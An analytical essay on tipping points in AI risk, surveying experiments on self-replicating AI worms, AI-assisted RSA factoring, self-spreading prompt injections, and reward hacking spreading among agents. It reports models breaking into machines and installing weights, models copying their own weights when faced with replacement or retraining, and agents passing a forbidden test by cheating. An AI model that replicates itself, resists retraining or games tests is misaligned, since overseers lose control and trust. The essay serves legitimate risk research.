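Sweden reversed Arthur's own example of lock-in, the side of the road people drive on, when the whole country switched from left to right one morning in September 1967. No driver could have made this change alone, but the government could move everyone at once. Arthur also used supersonic aircraft to illustrate how a technology improves with use, yet airlines ended supersonic passenger flights in 2003 because they were no longer profitable. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended almost all production of CFCs,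 the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, although industry had relied on them for decades.

CFCs came from a limited number of factories that inspectors could find, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Stopping people from copying released model weights is much harder. Weights do lose importance with age, because most users move on to better models and defenders fix the flaws that an old model can find, so the harm a model can do may shrink even though its release can't be undone. This is less reassuring for biology, where defenders can't patch the human body as they patch software.

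### Why a late warning is worth less

Without hysteresis, a warning that comes a month after a threshold has been crossed costs a month of harm, and people can then reverse the cause and return to where they were. With hysteresis, the same reversal is no longer enough. In the model of overloaded defenders, with R₀ at 1.01, the required response grows with the outbreak:

| Copies when defenders respond | Cut in R₀ needed to eliminate them |
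|---|---|
| Very few | 1% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 4,000 or more | 26% |

Shortly after the crossing, a modest improvement in security would still work. Later, defenders would need a much larger one, and they would already be overloaded. A warning sign based on the number of copies, or on the damage they do, would therefore tend to appear after modest improvements had stopped working.

Once a model's weights are published, a warning that the model is dangerous can only help defenders prepare, because it can't change who has the weights. This gives developers a reason to wait, as in Dixit's theory. If next month's tests may show that a model is dangerous, a developer that holds the weights until then can still choose whether to publish them.

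Waiting also deprives users of the model's benefits in the meantime, and a rival may publish something equally capable anyway. At the current pace, one developer's restraint might delay access to a given ability by only a few months. That delay could still help if defenders with early access can fix the most serious flaws before it ends.

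## How differences among targets and users soften a threshold

In the adoption example above, every company valued the AI tool equally, so they all adopted it at the same price. Real companies differ, and so do computers, safeguards and attackers. *Heterogeneity* means that different targets, attackers or users are affected at different capability levels. It often turns a sudden jump into a gradual change, but in some cases it doesn't, and in a few it starts the jump.

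### Many abrupt failures can add up to a gradual one

Suppose each target withstands attack until AI capability reaches a certain level, and then fails completely. The share of targets that have failed at capability c is the share whose level is at or below c, so the total follows the distribution of those levels, however abruptly each target fails. If the levels are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share is

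Φ((c − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It reaches 10% when capability is 1.28σ below the mean and 90% when it is 1.28σ above. If capability rises by one unit a year, this gives:

| Standard deviation | From 10% to 90% of targets broken | From 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | instant | instant |
| 0.1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 15 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
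| 2 | 5.1 years | 4.7 years |

AI progress is the same in every row, so someone who forecasts capability perfectly but doesn't know how much the targets vary still can't tell whether defenders will have three months or five years.

Researchers can measure this spread by attacking the same sample of targets every year. If 1% fail one year and 10% the next, the standard deviation is about 0.96 years of capability growth, and half the targets should fail about 15 months after the second test. This estimate assumes that the targets' security levels are roughly normally distributed. If many targets just meet the same minimum security standard, the share broken could stay near 10% for a while and then jump.

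### Why the average follows a power law

Heterogeneity also softens the effect of repeated attempts. On any single problem, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with k. Yet Brown and colleagues, working on mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues, working on attempts to get past AI safeguards, both found in 2024 that the average over many problems improved much more slowly. It followed a power law,

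−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants. When success is close to 100%, the left side is almost the same as the average failure rate.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reexamined both datasets, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts that tested safeguards. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed did shrink exponentially as attempts increased. The average shrank slowly because a few cases had a tiny chance of success per attempt, and these accounted for almost all the failures that remained after many attempts.

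A simple example shows the same pattern. If a model solves a problem half the time, its chance of failing k independent attempts in a row is 1/2^k. For a large set of problems whose chances of being solved are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average chance of failing all k attempts is 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Failure rate, one problem at 50% | Average failure rate, mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
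| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1% |

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate across problems falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means there are more very hard problems. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the average failure rate.

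Attackers got past the safeguards of one small open-weight model on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. Because there were no very hard cases, their average success rose faster than any power law. Safeguards that are equally mediocre everywhere therefore fail more abruptly than ones that are very strong in some places.

The result also gives developers some advance warning, because they can measure how single-attempt success varies across problems and use the distribution to predict the success rate after many more attempts. In tests on synthetic data, this method cut the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold compared with fitting the average curve directly. Like the earlier formulas for repeated attempts, the method assumes that attempts are independent.

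### When people react to one another

In these examples, each target fails or holds regardless of the others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied people whose choices depend on how many others have already acted. In one example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join once one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and the riot grows until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter needed two instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

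Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. If F(r) is the share of people who will join once a share r is rioting, the share rioting at the next step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Suppose thresholds are normally distributed, and people need 25 others on average before they join. With a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops at about 4 people, but at 13 nearly everyone joins. Granovetter puts the critical value at about 12.2, where the final number jumps from about 6 to nearly 100. Greater heterogeneity causes the cascade here because it produces more people who are willing to join early.

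Some of these cascades are fragile. When Granovetter's group simulated the first crowd with people who gave more weight to their friends than to strangers, the most common result was a single rioter. If the crowd is instead a random sample from a city with the same even spread of thresholds, there is a 51% chance that either nobody riots or only one person does, because somebody near the start of the chain is missing.

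Differences can also remove a jump, and large enough differences between companies do so in the adoption example. Suppose the tool's value without other users still averages 5 a month but now varies between companies, and everyone else's use still adds as much as 5.

| Standard deviation of value | As the cost falls | As the cost rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | jumps from 0 to 100% at a cost of 5 | drops from 100% to 0 at 10 |
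| 1 | climbs to 12%, then jumps to almost 100% at 6.8 | slips to 88%, then drops to almost 0 at 8.2 |
| 3 | climbs smoothly, from 10% at 9.3 to 90% at 5.7 | returns along the same path |

The jump and the hysteresis both disappear once the standard deviation exceeds about 2. In general, with normally distributed values, adoption is smooth if the gain from everyone else's use is less than about 2.5 standard deviations. Each new group of adopters then persuades fewer companies than it contains, so adoption stops spreading. But a moderate amount of heterogeneity makes the jump happen earlier, at a cost of 6.8 instead of 5 in the example.

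Nobody seems to have measured this balance for AI. It could matter for safety as well as sales, for instance if some developers would drop a burdensome precaution only after enough of their rivals had dropped it.

### Weakest links and shared software

When an attacker needs to break into only one target, the risk can rise quickly even if the share of broken targets rises gradually. With 1,000 targets and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one has failed goes from 10% to 90% in about ten and a half months, while the share of targets broken takes 2.6 years to rise as much. The chance of at least one failure also makes this rise roughly three years before the average target fails. Differences among targets make this threshold come earlier, and the strength of the best-protected targets doesn't affect it.

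A thousand companies that run the same program may have almost the same failure point, because anyone who finds a serious flaw in it can use the flaw against all of them. Suppose experts are unsure when AI will be able to find such a flaw, with a standard deviation of one year, while differences in the companies' own settings spread their failures with a standard deviation of only 0.1 years. In a forecast, the expected share of companies broken would rise from 10% to 90% over 2.6 years. In any actual future, the share would rise that much in three months. Uncertainty about the date makes the forecast gradual and is easy to mistake for variety among targets, but only variety softens the threshold itself.

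The same uniformity helps defenders, because one patch can protect everyone. But companies install patches at different times, so the protection spreads gradually even when the danger appeared suddenly. Variety also hinders an ordinary worm more than it hinders an AI system that can work out unfamiliar devices, like the small model in Zhou and Freeman's test.

### Highly connected machines

How something spreads depends partly on how differences in vulnerability or connections are arranged. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, modeled infections on networks where most machines have few links but a small number have very many. An infected machine recovers at rate 1 and infects each neighbour at rate λ. If every machine had six links, simple theory predicts that the infection would die out whenever λ was below 1/6. Their network also averages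 six links per machine but has no threshold. In a large enough network, some machines stay infected at any λ above zero, and for small λ their share is about 2e^(−1/(3λ)).

| Spreading rate λ | Every machine has six links | Scale-free network, six links on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | dies out | 3 in a million infected |
| 0.05 | dies out | 0.3% infected |
| 0.1 | dies out | 7% infected |

This is a softer outcome than a threshold, since the infected share rises from zero without a jump. But there is no longer a level below which defenders are safe. Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the infected share by a factor of 28 but doesn't end the infection.

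A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a well-connected machine than to an ordinary one. Infections therefore keep reaching the machines that spread them furthest, and an estimate of R based on a typical machine is too low. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's equations, the threshold is the mean number of links divided by the mean of the squared number of links. If 99% of machines have 5 links and 1% have 500, the threshold is about 0.004. If all the machines had the same number of links, with the same average, it would be 0.1. Limiting the 500-link machines to 50 links each would raise the threshold to 0.11.

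As evidence, they analysed the lifetimes of 814 computer viruses reported between 1996 and 2000. Some types survived for an average of 14 months while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. The ordinary theory could explain this only if all of these viruses happened to be just above the threshold. The scale-free model explains the pattern more naturally, but slow installation of antivirus software could also explain the long survival.

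The complete absence of a threshold is an idealisation, because every real network has a largest hub. The follow-up paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, recovers the usual threshold in networks where nodes with very many links are exponentially rare. The viruses of the 1990s travelled largely along existing contacts between people, through email and shared files. The shape of the contact network matters less for a program that attacks internet addresses at random, because it can reach machines outside those contacts.

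### A few copies that do most of the spreading

Copies can also differ in how much they spread even when every machine is equally easy to reach. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that a small minority of SARS patients caused most infections. They described this unevenness with a parameter k, where smaller values mean more uneven spread, and estimated it at about 0.16 for SARS.

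Putting that value into the branching model at R = 1.5 changes the outlook for a single introduction:

| | Even spread | As uneven as SARS |
|---|---|---|
| First copy makes no others | 22% | 69% |
| Chance of lasting growth | 58% | 10% |
| Average size of generation 10, if growth lasts | about 100 | about 570 |

Most introductions die out, and the rest grow explosively. Both columns have the same R, so the outbreaks that survive must be larger to make up for those that don't.

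The critical value is still R = 1, but when spread is uneven, defenders can learn less from early introductions that die out. At R = 1.5, the chance that nine introductions in a row all die out is about 1 in 2,600 if spread is even, but 38% if it is as uneven as that of SARS. Self-copying AI would probably spread unevenly, since a copy that finds an administrator's passwords can reach far more machines than one on a television box. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also found that control measures work better when they target the individuals who spread most, which here would mean protecting administrators' accounts first.

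### Encryption keys that fail one length at a time

Encryption is a real case in which the failure points are known in advance. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. The longer the product, the more work it takes. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attempts, gives these figures:

| Length in bits | Factored | Work |
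|---|---|---|
| 795 | December 2019 | 900 processor-core-years |
| 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 processor-core-years |
| 862 | September 3, 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| 896 | September 19, 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 | not yet | about 30 times the 896-bit work |
| 1,536 | not yet | about 3 million times |
| 2,048 | not yet | about 35 billion times |

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition set the first of the September records with AI assistance. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring the 896-bit number with Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, so the result came from better engineering rather than a new mathematical attack.

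Factoring records depend on effort as well as ability. Two were set in 16 days after six and a half years without one, which looks like a threshold effect. But by the standard formula for the best known method, factoring the 896-bit number takes only about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit one. People with enough hardware could probably have factored the larger number earlier if somebody had written the software.

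The remaining lengths are much further apart. If the amount of computation people could do doubled every year, 1,024-bit keys would become breakable about five years after 896-bit keys, and 2,048-bit keys about 35 years after. The largest computing companies could already break a 1,024-bit key. This would take thirty times the work of an 896-bit key, or 900 GPU-years, which is about a month on 10,000 processors. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that keys in practical use are about 2,000 bits or longer.

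Failures that come in a known order give useful warning. Nadia Heninger, who worked on the 2019 and 2020 records, says in SciTechDaily that people need regular records to update their key-size recommendations. The US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035.

A standard key length removes some of that gradation. If most organisations follow guidance to use 2,048-bit keys, those keys all become breakable at about the same level of capability. Attackers would still have to break each key separately, which would spread out the damage, but they may be able to reuse part of the work. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes a method from Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers that begins with one preparatory computation, which takes about as much work as breaking one key. Each further 1,024-bit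 key then takes about one-thirtieth of the usual work, so breaking 1,000 keys would take about as much work as breaking 34 separately. Nobody has implemented the method, and the estimate comes from a mathematical model.

Even keys of the same length can fail at different capability levels, depending on how people use them. In another experiment that Antipov describes, two DeepMind agents forged a 1,024-bit signature with 391 core-years of computing, whereas factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years. The forgery only works against a service that will answer about four billion requests the attacker chooses. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure.

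As computing power grows, it defeats one key length after another, but a new method could defeat many lengths at once. A large quantum computer would do this to RSA, which is why organisations are moving to "post-quantum" algorithms. In late November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the study concerned theoretical attacks on post-quantum algorithms and left RSA intact. If nearly everyone adopts the same replacement, a serious flaw in it would expose them all at once, without the warning they would get if shorter keys were broken first.

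### Uneven adoption and people who fill the gaps

Users differ too. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. If an AI model suddenly became good enough for some task, these businesses would start using it at different times because their needs, staff and rules differ.

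Within a business, the work that AI can't yet do limits how much AI raises output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Releases may have risen less than coding because writing code is only part of producing a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding was about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by no more than 56%. The 180% is the top of a range, so this arithmetic is only illustrative.

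Some people draw a general argument for smoothness from this. Suppose a job consists of 100 equal tasks, and AI can do 5 of them. People do the other 95. Later AI can do 15, and people do 85. At no point does AI abruptly take over, because people are always filling in for whatever it can't do. The whole job speeds up as follows:

| Tasks AI can do | AI ten times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast |
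|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 15 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90 | 5.3 times | 9 times |
| 99 | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 100 times |

The argument works well for the first half of the tasks, where AI's speed hardly matters, but badly for the last few. When AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating the last task doubles the speed of the whole job, because that task was taking half the time. Human help therefore delays much of the speedup until AI can do almost all the tasks without it, unless AI is also slowest at the hardest tasks.

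Human gap-filling also requires suitable people who are available and willing. Expert criminals can do the steps that an AI system gets wrong, so AI should become useful to them before it becomes useful to novices, which spreads the harm out over time. A self-copying AI system on a hacked machine may have nobody to complete a step it can't manage, unless it can pay or trick someone into helping. Human gap-filling is therefore least likely to soften the threshold at R = 1.

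## Laboratory experiments on AI systems that spread

To copy itself without help, an AI system must find another computer, break in, move its files there and get them running. Researchers first tested these skills separately. For *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping them running for a long time. They found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the steps involved and were improving rapidly.

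According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, scored above 50% in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. That standard is generous, since a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to meet it. The UK AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These scores are for separate tasks, however, and a model with an independent 60% success rate in each of the four areas would get through all four only 13% of the time.

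### Breaking into a machine and installing a copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in more than 1,000 runs, published in May 2026. In the main test, a model started on one machine and received the address of a second, which ran a website with one easily exploited flaw. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the model to break into the second machine and install a working AI model there. They gave it no further help.

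The results for three successive Claude models show where the attempts failed:

| Runs that reached each stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started without refusing | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights to it | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the software that runs the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
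| Copy answered requests | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 could copy them but mostly failed at the last step, getting the installed model to answer. Opus 4.6 usually managed that step too, so the rate of complete success rose from 16% to 81% in three months. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on the last step alone, it would have succeeded in about 60% of its runs.

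Complete successes alone would have given little warning. With so few runs, 2 out of 36 and 6 out of 37 could easily reflect the same underlying rate. But the share of runs that copied the weights rose from 22% to 86% between the same two models, which is far too large a change to be chance. There was even less warning with OpenAI's models. GPT-5 had no complete successes in 47 runs and GPT-5.1 had none in 85, and then GPT-5.4 had 12 in 36. This pattern fits the mathematical models of success on a chain of tasks, although the evidence comes from one easy target.

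The Claude and GPT models installed copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than of themselves, because their own weights sit on their developers' servers. These results therefore suggest what open-weight models might do once they are equally capable. Some open-weight models could already copy their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 47 runs, and the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48. The smaller model needs a single high-end graphics processor, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent.

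The three-machine chain also used Qwen3.6-27B and took 2 hours 41 minutes. It began on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw. The researchers gave one prompt at the start, with no attack code or information about later targets, and each copy passed the prompt to the next. They report a single demonstration, which doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed.

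In other tests, the researchers restarted each copy themselves and pointed it at a new target. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first link in the chain, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets also differed between links, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse at copying themselves.

### A worm that writes its own attacks

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, described a system that had to find its own targets. The system used an open-weight model from 2025 to study each machine and devise an attack for it. The team, led from the University of Toronto, withheld parts of the design to make the system harder to rebuild.

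The test network had 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one extra machine and had seven days to spread. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

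| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | |
| Identified its weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Took control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a copy | 306 | 88% |

The worm made about two attempts per machine. Only 32% of attempts produced a copy, but the worm reached almost twice that share of the machines because other copies could try again where one had failed. Most failures to take control came from mistakes in the attack code rather than a bad plan, so a model that wrote better code would probably have spread faster.

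The Claude models in Palisade's tests broke in easily but had trouble installing the copy. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, breaking in was the harder step, partly because the security flaws were more varied, and partly because the researchers had written special installation tools after the small model kept making errors. Some of the 88% success rate for installation is due to those tools. A skilled programmer can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, so the capability level at which a worm becomes practical depends on who builds it.

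The design also reduced the need for expensive hardware. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor, and copies on the other machines sent their queries to a model running elsewhere. To save equipment, the researchers ran all the models in the main experiment on their own shared processors. In a separate test, the worm set up a model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. A real worm that began with only one suitable machine might therefore spread more slowly.

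Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. When given public descriptions of these flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This matters because defenders may have only days to patch a newly published flaw before the first attacks that use it.

Conditions were otherwise easy for the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none had active defence software, but the researchers didn't design the worm to hide. Several times it rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, which is why they put the controls that contained it outside the simulated machines, where it couldn't change them.

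The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, then levelled off. A network of 33 machines leaves little room for exponential growth before the easy targets run out. R is also hard to estimate from the totals. The 321 agents (15 originals and 306 copies) produced 306 copies, an average of 0.95 each. This average is below one in any finite outbreak, however fast it grew, because every agent except the originals has exactly one parent. Researchers would have to estimate R from the early copies, which still had plenty of targets.

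### Small models on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study for Anthropic examined whether AI could spread without powerful processors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two of the experiments. In one, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, since no single box had enough memory. The model ran slowly. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is roughly a thousand words an hour.

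Saxton then tried a much smaller model, with one billion parameters, on a cheap home computer. The model was told to control only three listed devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's test proves little, but it illustrates the trade-off between a model's size and its reliability.

The other experiment used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. A worm on one of them had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working AI model there. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed every step, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also spread this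 way in these simplified tests.

The study demonstrated that GLM-5.2 could spread and that a much smaller model could run on very cheap television boxes, but it did not demonstrate a model that could do both. According to Saxton, the researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

However, they estimated from the rate at which small models had been improving that one could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Their doubling time of days is also a projection, not an observation. As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have tested either estimate. Researchers could check the first fairly easily by repeating the eight-device experiment with the newest small models. Success would show only that a small model can spread between devices that allow it access.

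When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If nothing else changed, this would raise an initial R of 0.6 to about 1.1, an increase that researchers would miss if they tested only the first generation. Most outbreaks would die out before the notes helped much, but one that lasted could pass an R of 1 without a new model or any change in the defences.

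### Why a success rate is not R

Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts against a machine that the researchers had made easy to attack. R also depends on how many suitable machines a copy can find and how long it survives. The following table assumes that a copy has time to try 100 machines before somebody removes it, and can only succeed on vulnerable ones. The success rates come from the Toronto and Palisade experiments, but the 100 attempts and the shares of vulnerable machines are invented.

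| Share of machines vulnerable | R if 32% of attempts on them succeed | R if 81% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 81 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 2% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.81 |

If 2% of machines are vulnerable, better hacking raises R from well below one to well above it, but if only 1% are, even the higher success rate isn't enough to raise R above one. The experiments all roughly correspond to the top row, where R is far above one.

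Nobody has measured the share of real machines that such a system could break into and use. Air and colleagues expect a shortage of these machines to be the main obstacle, because their models need servers with large graphics processors, and few such servers are reachable from the internet. The Toronto design relaxes that hardware requirement, and television boxes might remove it, but a worm would still need to find vulnerable devices.

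How long copies would survive is just as uncertain, because nobody tried to remove them in either the Palisade or the Toronto experiment. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, longer than a full seven-day run of the Toronto experiment. But that figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and an AI system that moves 119 gigabytes of weights and keeps a graphics processor busy may be easier to notice. However, defenders can't rely on seeing the weights move between infected machines. In some of Palisade's runs, the model instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, without any suggestion that it should. Such a download would look fairly normal on a machine already used for AI work.

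Outside experts have mostly objected to the artificial conditions. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that in Anthropic's study the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the prompts told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still "failed to demonstrate the headline."

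The missing login is the most serious problem for estimating R, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that it makes their results an upper bound. Their instruction to the models to spread matters less, because it is a reasonable way to test whether a model can spread, though it doesn't show whether a model would try without being told.

Watkins, whom Live Science interviewed about the Palisade experiment, worried more about human attackers using AI than about AI systems "roaming the internet". The experiments partly support this view, since in each one, people supplied the goal and much of the supporting software.

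### Ability and inclination

Whether an AI system spreads depends on its inclination to copy itself as well as its ability. In the formula for R, inclination affects the number of attempts, so a model that almost never tries to spread has an R close to zero, however skilled it is.

Leading models seem to rarely try to replicate in ordinary conditions. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as its measure of models' ability to do so rose from 5% to 60%. Researchers have seen attempts under special conditions. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a computer cluster and put them under pressure to keep a service running, over half of the models tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told that they would be replaced.

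Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) produced the largest effect by training Claude 3 Opus on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without this training. These experiments show that certain situations can bring out the behaviour, but not how often those situations arise in normal use.

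When a criminal releases a worm on purpose, the model does not have to tend to spread on its own, because the prompt tells it to spread and each copy passes the prompt on. The main obstacle is that the model may refuse. Palisade's success rates exclude refusals, which is reasonable for an attacker who can reword a request and try again. But nobody is there to reword it in a chain of copies, so a refusal counts as a failure. At the third link of the chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs and produced six working copies, a success rate of 6% without the refusals and 1.4% with them.

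Refusals could therefore keep R below one even when a model has the necessary skill. This protection is weak for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove their guardrails. A deliberate worm will probably be feasible before spontaneous replication becomes a serious risk, because a rogue system would need not only the ability to replicate but also an inclination to do so that persists in its copies. The most capable systems would also have to obtain their own closely guarded weights.

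### Instructions that copy themselves

An AI agent can also influence other agents without copying any weights. Agents read emails, files and messages, and may follow instructions hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection. If the instructions also make the agent repeat them in its own messages, they can spread from one agent to the next. A post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, describes Morris II, an early experimental worm of this kind.

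In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found such instructions in June, while testing its own models during the training of GPT-5.6. It used GPT-Red, an AI system that searches for attacks by sending a model a prompt, checking the response and trying again. The attacks were found in simulated tasks that involved tools such as email and calendars. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's goal was to make a model repeat an injection where others could read it.

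The simplest attack, sent in an email, led the agent to answer in Spanish and include the original message, with its hidden instructions, in the reply. Another, in a dataset, made the agent delete the report it was working on and copy the attack into a new file. A third spread through the workplace chat program Slack after leading the agent through several messages that seemed relevant to its task. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

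OpenAI found no sign of these attacks in real incidents. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, adds that the attacks had no effect outside simulated tools. The examples show that a model can pass on an injection, but estimating a replication rate would also require data on how many agents read each infected message and how many of those agents obey it.

The whole "copy" is a short text, so spreading it doesn't require moving hundreds of gigabytes. The next generation could begin as soon as another agent checks its email. Defenders have an advantage too, because a company that runs its model centrally can improve it for every user at once. OpenAI now trains its models to resist self-copying instructions. In its description of GPT-Red, it had already reported a sixfold cut in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. That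 figure may not apply to instructions hidden in emails and files, which are indirect. Companies can also limit which agents can send messages or change files.

### Ideas and cheating

Agents can be openly persuaded by one another as well as tricked by hidden instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an idea could spread through a team of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and an instruction to promote it, then used another AI model to rewrite the instruction repeatedly, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted another agent as infected if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

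A harmless belief, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily than a harmful one, such as the idea that AI should dominate humans. The harmful idea infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune.

In one version, the first agent could talk to only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. The second agent usually failed. Persuading several agents directly is therefore poor evidence that an idea can sustain itself, because R depends on whether newly persuaded agents persuade others. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

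Cheating seems to spread more readily. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass that test. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% did so anyway. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% did so after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

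To test how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were free to choose. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

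Part of that rise probably wasn't caused by the planted cheater. It had only six neighbours, so at most 3% of the free agents could see its code in the first round, yet 11% cheated, so most of the cheaters must have started by themselves. Vaid acknowledges that some did, and found in another experiment that seeing six honest teammates fail the test led 14% to cheat, compared with none when the record was empty. All 12 networks contained a planted cheater, so we can't tell how far cheating would have spread without one. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

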